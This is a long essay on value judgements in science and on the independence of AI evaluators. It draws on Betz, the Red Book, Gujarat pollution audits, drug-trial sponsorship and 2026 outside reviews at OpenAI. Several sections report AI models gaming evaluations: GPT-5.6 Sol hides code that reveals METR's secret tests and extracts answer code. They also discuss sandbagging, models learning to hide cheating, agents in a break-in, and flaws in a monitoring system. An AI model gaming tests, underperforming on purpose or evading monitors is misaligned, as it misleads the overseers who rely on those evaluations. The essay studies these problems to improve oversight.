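The pathologists could have published two counts, one with the borderline growths and one without. Betz (2013) recommends this kind of answer in general in *In defence of the value free ideal*. He agrees that scientists must make arbitrary choices if they have to give plain answers under uncertainty, but he denies that they have to give such answers.

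Scientists can report a range or analyse the evidence with several models. They can make a finding conditional, for example by saying what follows if a certain error rate is acceptable. If they know very little, they can say that an outcome is possible but that they cannot tell how likely it is. Betz thinks they should keep weakening a claim until it is as secure as the facts policymakers already take for granted, such as that coal burns. Unlike Jeffrey, he does not require scientists to give a probability. His motive is partly democratic, since he wants elected institutions rather than a handful of experts to set a society's goals.

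Betz takes as a model the guidance that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change gives its authors, which distinguishes six levels of knowledge about a quantity. At the lowest level, authors report that they understand the process poorly. As knowledge improves, they can give the direction of a change, then its order of magnitude, a range, a probability, and finally a full probability distribution. As Betz reads the guidance, experts who cannot agree on a range should give an order of magnitude instead.

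Douglas objected in 2009 that every statement of uncertainty is itself uncertain, so a scientist must still judge whether the statement is accurate enough. Betz quotes this and replies that some hedged claims leave almost no room for error. He seems right, because a scientist who says that nobody knows how a process works is unlikely to be wrong.

But such claims may be too weak to use. A legislator who hears only that a disaster is "possible" has learned little, so an adviser who wants to be useful has to say more and risk being wrong. Even with a scale of set phrases, an adviser whose confidence falls between "likely" and "very likely" must decide which way to err. Steele concludes in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* that people who advise governments have to make value judgements for practical reasons like these.

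Somebody must also decide which uncertainties are worth reporting. *Technocratic legitimacy and the value-free ideal* (2023) observes that one can almost always make a reasonable technical case for a different method or more data. A company with enough money can usually find a qualified expert to make that case. An evaluator who reported every such alternative would let any well-funded party keep a finding unsettled indefinitely.

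Betz concedes that scientists may lack the resources to identify every uncertainty, and he treats value-free science as an ideal to approach. Dressel's *Inductive risk* discusses a similar version of this ideal, in which scientists avoid significant value judgements "as much as possible". In practice this brings the two sides quite close. Betz notes that Douglas herself favours findings conditional on stated values, and Rudner thought objectivity required scientists to be precise about their value judgements.

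### Three scores for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026 METR (2026) tried to measure the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. As eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains, a horizon of ten hours means that the model succeeds half the time at tasks that would take a person about ten hours. The figure does not measure how long the model can run.

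Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. On one task, Sol hid code in its trial submissions that revealed the secret tests METR would use to mark its work. On another, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon under three different rules for scoring such attempts.

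| Cheating attempts count as | Time horizon | 95% interval | What the figure describes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | What Sol achieves within the rules | Sol might have solved some of these tasks honestly |
| Nothing; METR discards them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | How Sol does when it does not cheat | Several informative long tasks have no data left |
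| Successes | Over 270 hours | Not given | What Sol can get past the scorer by any means | It rewards Sol for finding bugs in the test |

The standard rule, which counts cheating as failure, puts Sol roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. If cheating counts as success, Sol's time horizon is nearly seven weeks of full-time work.

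METR did not consider any of the figures robust. The highest is far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks. The middle one has an interval that extends past five years of full-time work. Even the lowest depends on how well METR detected the cheating, and METR believes the wording of its prompts and instructions can affect how often a model cheats. For an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR had given a much tighter range of 75 to 350 minutes.

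Suppose a regulator required extra safeguards for any model with a horizon above 40 hours. Under the standard scoring rule, 40 hours is the top of Sol's 95% confidence interval. If we loosely treat that interval as a statement of probability, the chance that Sol exceeds 40 hours is very roughly 2.5%. The adjudicator with a 10% cut-off would therefore clear Sol, while the one with a 1% cut-off would require the safeguards. If METR discarded the cheating attempts, its best estimate would be well over 40 hours and both adjudicators would require them, so the choice of scoring rule changes the outcome only for the adjudicator with the 10% cut-off.

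METR published all three figures with the assumption behind each, much as Betz would recommend. But it also said plainly that it did not believe Sol would enable fully automated AI research or that Sol met OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. It based this verdict on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. The verdict may well be correct, but METR did not say how likely it thought a mistake was, which a reader with a 1% cut-off would need to know.

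METR also had to interpret the cheating. It was somewhat reassured that Sol misbehaved openly and that OpenAI had noticed and reported incidents, because this suggested that OpenAI would also catch something worse. METR said it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. A drop in detected cheating could therefore mean that a model is safer or that it is better at hiding its cheating, much as the rat data fitted two theories about low doses.

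### The Red Book and its inference options

American regulators struggled with similar problems over chemicals in the 1970s. In 1983 a National Research Council committee advised them in *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government*, usually called the Red Book. The report distinguished risk assessment, which describes the possible harm from a substance, from risk management, which involves weighing that harm against other considerations and choosing a response.

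The committee wanted agencies to maintain "a clear conceptual distinction" between the two, according to the *Recommendations* chapter. If people suspect that the cost of a ban has influenced the science, they may trust neither the science nor the ban. But the committee opposed a proposal in Congress to move risk assessment into a separate organisation. It had surveyed the agencies and found no clear evidence that separating the staff reduced the influence of policy on the science. Separation also made it harder for assessors and regulators to communicate. Assessors need to know which options the regulator is considering so that they can estimate people's exposure under each. Regulators need to hear directly how weak the evidence is and how much depends on the assumptions.

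This casts doubt on any plan to isolate fact-finders completely. It gives little support to developers who judge their own models, because the committee was writing about public agencies and still wanted outsiders to check their work. An independent panel would review each important assessment and publish its criticisms, and nobody could serve on a panel that reviewed their own agency. The agency would not have to accept the criticisms, but it should discuss the important ones in public.

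The committee did not claim that risk assessment could be entirely free of policy. Assessors constantly face gaps in the evidence that they could fill in several scientifically plausible ways, which the committee called inference options. For example, an assessor who knows what a high dose does to rats must choose a mathematical model to estimate what a low dose does. An inference guideline specifies that choice in advance. As the chapter *Inference Guidelines for Risk Assessment* explains, assessors then apply the guideline to every chemical instead of choosing again each time.

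The choice still mixes science with policy. But regulators can make it in public, before anyone knows whose product it will hurt, and critics can see what they chose. A general rule is also harder to tailor to a particular result.

Guidelines have failed when agencies made them too rigid or adopted them without following proper procedure. In 1980 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration published several hundred pages of rules on identifying carcinogens, hoping to stop repeating the same arguments about every chemical. By the time of the Red Book, the agency had not used them in any published assessment. A court threw out the Consumer Product Safety Commission's guidelines because the public had no chance to comment. The Red Book's committee preferred to let assessors depart from a guideline if they gave a scientific reason. The EPA says it has built the book's principles into its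 practice.

*Technocratic legitimacy and the value-free ideal* argues that scientists and policymakers use the distinction to keep up a "façade of value-freedom" by pretending that only risk managers think about consequences. This is a fair criticism of how some people use the distinction, but not of the committee, which openly admitted that assessment involves policy.

METR's practice of counting cheating attempts as failures works like an inference guideline, since METR did not invent it for Sol. It is a sensible default for comparing models, because it stops them from climbing the rankings by exploiting bugs. But it errs on the wrong side for detecting danger, because it may understate what a model can do. A regulator writing guidelines for AI might reasonably require scores both with and without this rule whenever the two fall on opposite sides of a threshold. It would also need guidelines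 on how hard testers must try to elicit an ability before a low score counts as reassuring.

### Where science runs out

Some questions of fact can be put to science, but no practical amount of research could answer them. In a 1972 article in the journal *Minerva*, the physicist Alvin Weinberg called such questions "trans-scientific". One example was whether a very small dose of radiation, 150 millirems, raises the mutation rate in mice by half a percent. A direct test with 95% confidence would take about eight billion mice. He also included the chance of extremely rare events, such as a catastrophic reactor accident, because nobody can build a thousand reactors and watch them for centuries.

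Weinberg, who ran Oak Ridge National Laboratory, thought scientists had a duty to say where science ends and trans-science begins. Past that point they have no special authority, and the public has a stronger claim to take part. By this standard, whether Sol can escape from a particular test environment is a scientific question, but the chance that a future model will cause a catastrophe by escaping human control is, for now, a trans-scientific one. An expert may still be able to make a better-informed guess than other people, but should present it as a guess.

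The line between fact and value judgement is not always easy to draw, and people have reasons to move it. A company may say that science cannot answer the question yet if it fears a ruling, or that the question is purely technical if it fears public opinion. In *The Fifth Branch* (1990), a study of the scientists who advise the EPA and the Food and Drug Administration, Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and law, found that advisers and officials negotiated case by case what counted as science and what counted as policy. Advice tended to succeed politically when they had some room to negotiate, and insisting on a strict separation did not reliably give it more authority.

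Jasanoff's finding is compatible with a distinction between facts and value judgements, since counting tumours is a different activity from deciding how much dioxin to allow. But if people negotiate the boundary, it matters who takes part and whether others can see the result. ARC Prize and OpenAI argued openly about which harness was fair, and ARC Prize eventually published both scores with labels. If a developer and an evaluator settled such a question in a private contract, readers would see one score and might not know there had been a choice.

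### What can still be kept apart

An evaluator who must answer yes or no has to judge how bad each kind of mistake would be, but need not make that judgement for everyone else. Carrier (2021), in *What Does Good Science-Based Advice to Politics Look Like?*, suggests that advisers state social values as separate premises, without endorsing them, and work out several policies to suit different goals. For example, an evaluator who puts the probability that a model is dangerous at 5% could write that it counts as having crossed the threshold if a missed danger is at least 19 times as bad as a false alarm, which is the break-even ratio at that probability. People who disagree about how much worse a missed danger is could all use that statement.

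Such conditional findings should be the same whoever writes them, so a regulator can test whether the separation works. It could give the same test records and assumptions to two competent teams, one worried about AI and one relaxed about it. If the teams reached similar conditional findings but different verdicts, the method would have separated facts from values fairly well. If their findings differed in line with their attitudes to AI, values would still be influencing some part of the analysis.

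Ranges need a different check. When evaluators publish many 95% intervals, later and better measurements should fall inside about 95% of them. An evaluator could cheat on this check by making every interval very wide. METR's range of 13 to 11,400 hours for Sol would probably contain the later measurement, but it would not help anyone make a decision. Regulators should also ask how often a range was narrow enough to change what they did.

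A public list of exceptions would be the best evidence of whether guidelines that fix evaluators' assumptions in advance are working. If the exceptions nearly always favoured developers, or nearly always went against them, the guideline would not be restraining anyone. Evaluators could also rescore old tests under the opposite assumption and count how many verdicts change. A guideline should go to public comment if it often changes the verdict, but it is not worth a long dispute if it rarely does.

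METR's records of Sol's attempts would be good material for a first trial. Two teams could separately decide which attempts were cheating, without knowing how each decision would affect the score. If their decisions produced time horizons of 10 and 12 hours, the classification of borderline cases would hardly matter, but if they produced 10 and 60, a regulator would know that the standard figure depends heavily on who classifies the attempts.

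## Are evaluators reliable when the firm they assess employs or pays them?

OpenAI's own staff would sort Sol's attempts into honest ones and cheating ones with a launch in mind, while an outside team would gain nothing from either answer. Testing involves many such choices, including how hard to try to elicit an ability, when to stop, which runs to discard as faulty and which set-up to report. If the developer makes these choices, its interests can influence the findings before anyone discusses whether the risk is acceptable. A safety committee or a citizens' assembly may then deliberate carefully about a number that is already biased toward the company.

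### Five set-ups and one result

Suppose a model is over a capability threshold, and its developer could defend testing it with any of five set-ups. Each set-up has a 60% chance of revealing the dangerous ability, independently of the others. A developer that commits to one set-up beforehand will miss the ability 40% of the time. A developer that tries all five and then chooses which to report can report a reassuring result unless all five reveal the ability. That happens only about 8% of the time (0.6⁵), so the developer can report a reassuring result about 92% of the time.

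This can happen even when everyone is honest. An engineer may suspect a bug in the harness and try another set-up when a score is alarming, but move on when the score is as low as she expected. If the staff in this example stopped at the first reassuring result, they would run only 2.3 set-ups on average, and they might sincerely believe that the earlier ones were faulty.

The reporting rule matters as much as the quality of each test. The table assumes that each set-up also raises a false alarm about a safe model 5% of the time.

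| Reporting rule | Dangerous model passes | Safe model raises an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| One set-up, fixed beforehand | 40% | 5% |
| Run all five, report the most reassuring | 92% | Almost never |
| Run all five, go with the majority | 32% | 0.1% |
| Run all five, treat any alarm as a finding | 1% | 23% |

Treating any alarm as a finding amounts to reporting the model's highest score, which OpenAI also did when it announced Astra. Reporting the highest score is cautious when testing for danger, even though it makes a product look better in an advertisement. But it would also raise false alarms about nearly one in four safe models, so a developer should be free to respond to an alarm with more tests, provided it also reports the alarm.

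People who use the result need to know how the developer chose the test set-up. Someone who initially thinks the model has a 50% chance of being dangerous, then hears that it passed, should lower that estimate to about 30% if the developer fixed one set-up beforehand, but only to 48% if the developer picked the most reassuring of five.

The example's 92% figure is too high for real set-ups, because their results are not independent. A model that deliberately performs badly in one set-up may do so in the others. If all five always agreed, the developer would miss the ability 40% of the time, even if it could choose among them. The true figure would lie between 40% and 92%, and outsiders cannot estimate it unless the developer discloses how many set-ups it tried.

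This argument is theoretical, and most of the evidence about firms that pay for their own assessments comes from older fields.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, factories with a high potential for pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to submit a yearly audit. They chose and paid their own auditors, who measured pollutants in the air and wastewater on three visits a year. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year test of a different arrangement, run with the state's regulator.

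The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. The researchers randomly moved 233 of them to a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid auditors a flat fee of 45,000 rupees (about $900) from a central pool.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges measured a random 20% of the readings again, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
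- In the second year, auditors whose readings came closest to these re-checks earned more.

Late in the second year, the colleges also re-checked a sample of plants under the old system, whose auditors did not expect re-checks. For particulates, an air pollutant, the auditors had recorded 7% of readings above the legal limit, while the re-checks found 59% above it. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings were just below the limit. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance. Plants reported paying 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, well below the roughly 40,000 that a proper audit of a typical textile plant would cost, so some auditors had probably not taken all the measurements.

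Under the new system, false reports of compliance fell by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once also reported compliance less often at the plants in the new one, so the improvement did not come only from recruiting more honest firms.

Pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, but this result is less solid than the finding about the auditors. A few very dirty plants under the old system account for part of the difference, and limiting their influence reduces the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14. The improvement came mainly from less water pollution at the worst plants, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. The worst plants risked the most from an honest report because the regulator kept its harshest penalties, such as cutting off electricity, mainly for readings many times over the limit.

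The experiment measured the effect of the whole package but not of each part, because every plant in the new system received all of them. Reported pollution rose sharply when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped. But the researchers introduced it everywhere at once, so this evidence is not experimental. Duflo and colleagues also doubt that the parts would work well separately. If nobody checked the readings, an auditor might take a higher fee and change nothing. With re-checks alone, auditors would still have a reason to seek a reputation for leniency.

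Gujarat made random assignment of auditors compulsory in 2015, according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* by J-PAL, the research network the four economists belong to. The new guidelines also require someone to double-check the auditors' work, as J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution* explains.

The same conflict of interest exists in AI, but Gujarat's remedy would be harder to apply. In Gujarat, a second team could repeat a measurement at the same outlet with the same equipment, so its result was a good guide to the true value, whereas a second team testing an AI model may share the first team's blind spots. Gujarat also had 34 to 42 audit firms to choose from each year, while only a few organisations can evaluate a frontier model. Most importantly, Gujarat's auditors reported to a regulator that could close a plant. An AI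 developer has much less reason to change anything if nobody can act on an honest evaluation.

### Drug companies and their trials

Sponsors can also influence evidence without anyone fabricating data. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review of medical research by Cochrane, covered 75 papers comparing company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the product worked. If half of the other studies found that a product worked, about 64% of the sponsored ones would. Sponsored studies were also 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion, although the evidence for this was of low quality. The data on harms were too sparse to show whether sponsorship made a difference.

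The usual measures of trial quality did not explain the gap. The reviewers found no difference between the two groups of studies in randomisation or patient follow-up. Sponsored studies were better at blinding, which means keeping people from knowing who received which treatment. An AI auditor could miss a similar bias even after confirming that a developer had run each test properly.

Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, found that psychiatric drugs appeared 49% more effective across the whole sample when their manufacturer sponsored the trial. To account for the possibility that companies sponsor trials of better drugs, Oostrom compared trials that tested the same drugs against each other under different sponsors. Wyeth Pharmaceuticals was the sole funder of 14 trials of its antidepressant Effexor against Eli Lilly's Prozac, and Effexor did better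 in 12 of them. Effexor did better in only one of the three trials with other funding.

Most of this effect arose because trials in which the sponsor's drug did well were more likely to be published. The effect shrank when Oostrom added unpublished trials. It was also smaller after leading medical journals began in 2005 to require researchers to register their trials in advance, though attitudes to openness changed in the same period and may explain part of the difference.

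Trial registration has not solved the problem either. The University of Oxford's *New review shows improved transparency in antidepressant drug trials* describes 30 trials of four antidepressants that American regulators approved between 2008 and 2013. Official records classed 15 of the trials as negative, but the scientific literature reported only seven of those accurately (47%, up from 11% for older antidepressants). The other eight were either unpublished or published as positive.

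According to *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*, results favoured the sponsor in 92% of trials with only industry funding and 80% of those with mixed funding. Trials with a publicly available protocol were no less likely to favour the sponsor. These percentages alone do not measure bias, because companies try to test drugs that work and successful trials are probably cited more often.

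Selective reporting is at least as much of a concern in AI as in drug research. A late-stage drug trial costs $35 million on average, so a company can rarely repeat one until it likes the result, but an AI developer can rerun many model tests within a day. The US Food and Drug Administration also had records of the negative antidepressant trials that journal readers never saw, whereas no authority routinely receives every test that an AI developer runs.

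The size of the effect in drug trials does not carry over to AI evaluations, because the incentives differ. A drug company wants its product to look effective, while an AI developer wants a model to look strong at programming and weak at making weapons, so the developer benefits from high scores on some tests and low scores on others. Researchers could measure the effect in AI directly by adapting Oostrom's method to compare developers' scores with outsiders' scores for the same models on the same tests.

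The case for sponsored research is that much of it would not otherwise exist. Industry funds an estimated 70% of clinical trials. Developers likewise pay for many evaluations that no government or charity has offered to fund, and critics can still examine a biased test if its method is published.

### Boeing's employees and the 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) delegates much of the work of certifying a new aircraft to engineers employed by the manufacturer, who act on the agency's behalf. There are serious arguments for this. The engineers know the aircraft, and the FAA's acting head told the Senate in 2019 that doing all the work in-house would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. Commercial flying also became much safer during the decades when the agency relied on delegation.

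In October 2018 and March 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. On each flight, a false reading from a single sensor activated MCAS, software that repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down. A 2020 report by the US House transportation committee found that in 2012 a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator and had considered the outcome "catastrophic". At least four Boeing employees authorized to act for the FAA knew of this, and the committee found no evidence that any of them had told the agency.

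Delegation was only part of the failure. In a 2021 settlement with federal prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. The officials they deceived were government employees deciding how much training airline pilots would need. Keeping that decision within the government did not help much, because the officials depended on Boeing for the facts.

In December 2020, Congress reformed the system rather than abolishing it. The new law required the FAA to approve the individual company employees who act on its behalf and prohibited managers from interfering with them.

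An AI company's safety staff face the same divided loyalties with less protection. A Boeing engineer who acts for the FAA has a duty to the agency, and the agency can take back the work it delegated. A developer's evaluators usually answer only to the developer. But aviation had long-established standards for what should happen when a sensor fails, so silence about a catastrophic result was hard to excuse. AI has few such standards, so an employee who says nothing about an odd result may honestly think there is nothing to report.

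### Rivals as evaluators

A competing developer has the skill to test a model and no commercial reason to flatter it. In early summer 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their in-house safety tests on each other's public models, and both published their results on 27 August. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's half of the exchange. Anthropic tested for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), whistleblowing, self-preservation, willingness to support misuse, and the ability to undermine safety evaluations and human oversight. All of these tests took place in simulated settings, with some of the safeguards outside the models switched off.

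Anthropic judged two of its competitor OpenAI's models favourably. These were o3 and o4-mini, which reason at length before they answer. VentureBeat's *OpenAI Anthropic cross tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks* reported that both companies found reasoning models resistant to jailbreaks, while general chat models such as OpenAI's GPT-4.1 were easier to misuse.

OpenAI (2025) defended the exchange as a way to keep testing each company's models against "new and challenging scenarios". This is useful because developers tend to write tests for the failures they expect, and a rival's tests may catch others. A rival's approval is also more credible than the developer's own and offers readers some reassurance, because the rival would profit from finding a scandal.

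But a rival has discretion too. In the five-set-up example, a tester who wanted to embarrass the developer of a safe model could find at least one alarming result 23% of the time. Anthropic and OpenAI also had a reason to be lenient with each other, since each knew the other was about to publish. Both could benefit from showing governments that the industry can check itself. A reader cannot easily tell whether competition made the testers too harsh or reciprocity made them too lenient.

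The exchange was also limited by access. Each company tested models that were already public, and OpenAI had launched GPT-5 by the time the results appeared. The tests could not have caught a problem in experimental models like those behind the Hugging Face break-in. Developers are unlikely to show competitors such models, so rivals will probably be most useful as critics of released products and of each other's test methods.

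### Models that rate their developer's work

Some developers now give part of the evaluator's job to their own models. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic acknowledged that it had used its own models to make the ratings.

There are good practical reasons for a large company to have a model rate its records. The company produces far more records than people could read, and a model can apply the same instructions to all of them without any confidential material leaving the company. Rating records of actual work may also be more reliable than a staff survey like the one METR criticised.

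A rater may share the faults of the system it rates. Claude might overlook a researcher's well-timed suggestion that rescued a project, and credit the model that finished it. A second Claude model might make the same mistake, so agreement between the two would be weak evidence that either is right.

If the rater wrongly credits Claude with 10% of the tasks that people led, and misses 10% of the tasks that Claude led, it would report a true share of 20% as 26%. But the same rater would have reported about 10% in February even if Claude had led nothing, and Anthropic reported less than 1%. If the company used the same rater and instructions for both months, wrongful credits must have been rare in February. They could have become more common by August, when more of the work presumably mixed human and machine effort. Even so, rating errors alone are unlikely to explain the whole increase.

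It is also unclear whether a high or a low figure would serve Anthropic better. A high figure helps to market Claude, but it could bring the company closer to its own threshold for automated AI research and the obligations that come with crossing it. Readers who suspect bias therefore do not know whether to adjust the figure up or down.

As a modest check, outsiders could rate a random sample of the same tasks without seeing the model's ratings. With 200 tasks and a true share of 26%, their estimate would have a margin of error of about six percentage points, which is small enough to expose a serious exaggeration.

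Anthropic has accepted a similar check on a written judgement. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of Anthropic's models acting on their own in ways that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. The company released the report with two reviews, one by its own staff and one by METR, so readers could compare the developer's conclusion with an outsider's. They cannot yet do this for the 26% figure.

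### What each remedy fixes

An evaluator's pay is only one source of bias, and a remedy for one source may leave the others untouched.

| Remedy | What it fixes | What it leaves | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests fixed in advance | Choosing a set-up after seeing the results | A developer can fix a weak test in advance | Smaller sponsorship effect among registered drug trials |
| Central payment | Dependence on the client for income | Dependence on the client for access | Part of the Gujarat package |
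| Random assignment | Shopping for a lenient evaluator | A shortage of qualified evaluators | Part of the Gujarat package |
| Re-testing | Careless or invented results | Mistakes that both testers make | Part of the Gujarat package |
| Rotation | Loyalty that grows over a long relationship | A new evaluator's wish to win clients | A three-year limit under Gujarat's old system did not prevent false reports |

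Setting the test plan in advance is the cheapest remedy and needs no new institution. Before testing the finished model, a developer would register its test set-ups, the number of attempts, the rule for stopping and how it would treat cheating. It would then publish every run. Staff could still run further tests if something unexpected came up, as long as they labelled them as later additions. Somebody other than the developer should approve the plan, since the developer could otherwise register a test that its model was sure to pass. Kalkar and colleagues propose that evaluators compete for work by submitting such plans, and that they be paid only if they follow the plan or justify their changes.

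Central payment can use private money. The US Environmental Protection Agency and vehicle manufacturers jointly fund the Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution, and committees independent of both funders evaluate its projects. In Britain, the Financial Conduct Authority can require a financial firm to pay for a review by a "skilled person", and can choose the reviewer itself. Kalkar and colleagues describe both arrangements as possible models for AI. They also warn against paying evaluators more for finding more failures, which would replace a reason to be lenient with a reason to exaggerate.

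Re-testing has to be more frequent in AI than it was in Gujarat. An audit team there could audit up to 15 plants a year. If inspectors re-check each plant with a probability of 20%, a team that falsifies its readings at all 15 has a 96% chance of at least one re-check. An AI evaluator with two clients would have only a 36% chance. With so few frontier developers, it would be reasonable to repeat at least part of every evaluation that clears a model near a threshold. Kalkar and colleagues propose a reserve within their pooled fund to pay for repeat tests, which neither the companies nor the original evaluator could veto.

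Rotation is the weakest of the five on its own. An auditor in Gujarat who had to leave one plant after three years still needed other plants to hire him, so a reputation for leniency helped him get work. Rotation also wastes time if each new evaluator needs months to learn a company's systems, and Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in such cases. If an outside body appointed the evaluator for a single, non-renewable term of perhaps three years, the evaluator would have time to learn the systems and would not need to please the company to stay. Brundage and colleagues would add a cooling-off period for people who move between auditing and the industry, because the hope of a job can influence an evaluator as much as the hope of a contract.

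Random assignment isn't practical until there are more evaluators to choose from, and both random assignment and central payment probably require legislation. Neither would force a developer to open its records. Even METR, which takes no payment for its risk assessments, needs companies' permission to see their records. Secure funding could make it easier for an evaluator to refuse bad terms, but an evaluator that refused would have nothing to report about the model.

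## What outside evaluators could see and publish at OpenAI in 2026

In 2026, METR and several other evaluators accepted limited access at OpenAI. OpenAI decided each time what they could see and had a say in what they published. They still reported facts missing from OpenAI's own announcements, so their experience helps show how much outsiders can establish when the developer sets the terms.

### Six days on the Hugging Face break-in

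Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research went to OpenAI's offices after the July break-in to investigate what the company's agents had done. OpenAI first gave them two days on site and later invited them back twice, for a total of six days, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

Three people could not read all the records in that time. They wrote in their August report that they "had to heavily delegate our analysis to AI agents", and warned that such agents have significantly worse judgement and reliability than human researchers. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote on X that the agents' output often left out key details or was wrong, overconfident or very hard to understand. He added that researchers lack good ways to understand what a group of AI agents is doing and aiming at.

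Mother Jones remarked that this was not exactly a complete study. The criticism is fair, but it affects some findings more than others. A researcher can open and check a message that an AI agent reports as incriminating, but if the agent reports that 50,000 other records contain nothing important, nobody has time to read them all. The investigators' account of what they found is therefore more reliable than any suggestion that there was nothing else to find.

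Researchers can use a manual check to put an upper limit on how much the AI agents missed. If they read a random 100 of the records that the agents had dismissed and found nothing important, they could be 95% confident that less than 3% of the dismissed records mattered. Out of 50,000 records, nearly 1,500 could still matter. Reading more would lower the limit, but researchers have little time for that on a six-day visit.

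The same two nonprofits also each sent one researcher, between 21 July and 11 August, to test the system OpenAI uses to monitor its agents. Under the terms described in The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the researchers could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. They had an escort on site and worked on OpenAI devices that never left the premises.

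OpenAI received the full 61-page report, and the public received a broad summary on 22 October, ten weeks after the work ended. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and METR and Redwood could not independently disclose those redactions, although they had been able to in some previous evaluations. Readers therefore could not tell whether OpenAI had removed minor details, such as file names, or serious flaws in the system.

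The summary revealed several vulnerabilities. OpenAI said it had patched all those that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood said they had not verified the fixes. They also said they expected more transparency in future evaluations.

### Promises of employee-like access

Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models covertly work against their developers, used the Hugging Face break-in to argue for much deeper access. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo pointed out that outsiders had usually tested the final version of a model shortly before release. Such tests could not have caught the break-in, which happened much earlier in development.

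By then two developers had promised to go further. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to control the pace of frontier development, with embedded evaluators as the first step, and pledged that Anthropic would host them. Sam Altman made the same promise for OpenAI that day. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) quotes his phrase "employee-like access".

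The phrase is ambiguous, because a salesperson and a senior researcher have very different access. In October, METR offered a more precise version, quoted in Mother Jones, in which evaluators would ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee who studies similar questions, including the training code and the company's simulation tools. Outsiders can check whether a company meets this standard. For example, if an OpenAI researcher who studies deception can search every training run, an evaluator with the same task should be able to do so.

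Apollo Research was excited by the pledges but warned in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that the result "may not amount to much" if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if their findings had little influence on the companies' decisions.

That autumn OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers who had been closely involved with METR's report on the break-in. According to Mowshowitz, the ostensible reason was that they had shared information inappropriately while working with outsiders on safety. He left open whether the dismissals were justified.

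When OpenAI announced its terms for embedded evaluators in November, all three researchers publicly criticized them as a retreat from Altman's pledge that made it easy for OpenAI to keep things hidden. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalled that outside auditors were negotiating with OpenAI over small improvements in access the week he left. He asked colleagues why anyone needed to negotiate when Altman had already made a public commitment, and wrote that nobody had a good answer.

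OpenAI may have had good reason to enforce its confidentiality rules, and the researchers may still be right about the evaluators' terms. They knew the company from the inside, but they may also judge it harshly because they had just lost their jobs. Either way, the dismissals could affect the evaluations, because an employee considering telling an evaluator about a problem now knows that three colleagues lost their jobs in a dispute about sharing information with outsiders.

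### The four agreements

OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* on 16 November. Transluce is a nonprofit that studies how AI models behave, and Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it works.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of the terms. Apollo described its terms in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), and UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* adds details about what OpenAI can withhold. Much less is known about METR's and Goodfire's terms, so the table has gaps.

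| Term | Apollo Research | METR | Transluce | Goodfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Could models covertly work against their developers, and would safeguards detect it? | How did models misbehave in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and what did its tests miss? | How good and how complete are OpenAI's own alignment evaluations? | What happens inside models during training, and how can staff correct unwanted behaviour? |
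| Duration | Four months, with a team of six | – | Six weeks from early December | – |
| Access | Agreed models and periods, with relevant code, data, training results and monitoring systems | Saved versions of the model, training and test records, and monitoring records from that run | A handful of models, including at least one internal-only model, with raw reasoning and selected evaluations | "Deep access" to internal models and systems |
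| Payment | – | None for METR's risk assessments in general | None; OpenAI covers computing and provides devices and workspace | – |
| Approval of evaluators' staff | – | – | OpenAI reviews and approves each person | – |
| Redaction | Confidential information, but not findings that are merely unfavourable | – | Intellectual property and other non-public information | – |
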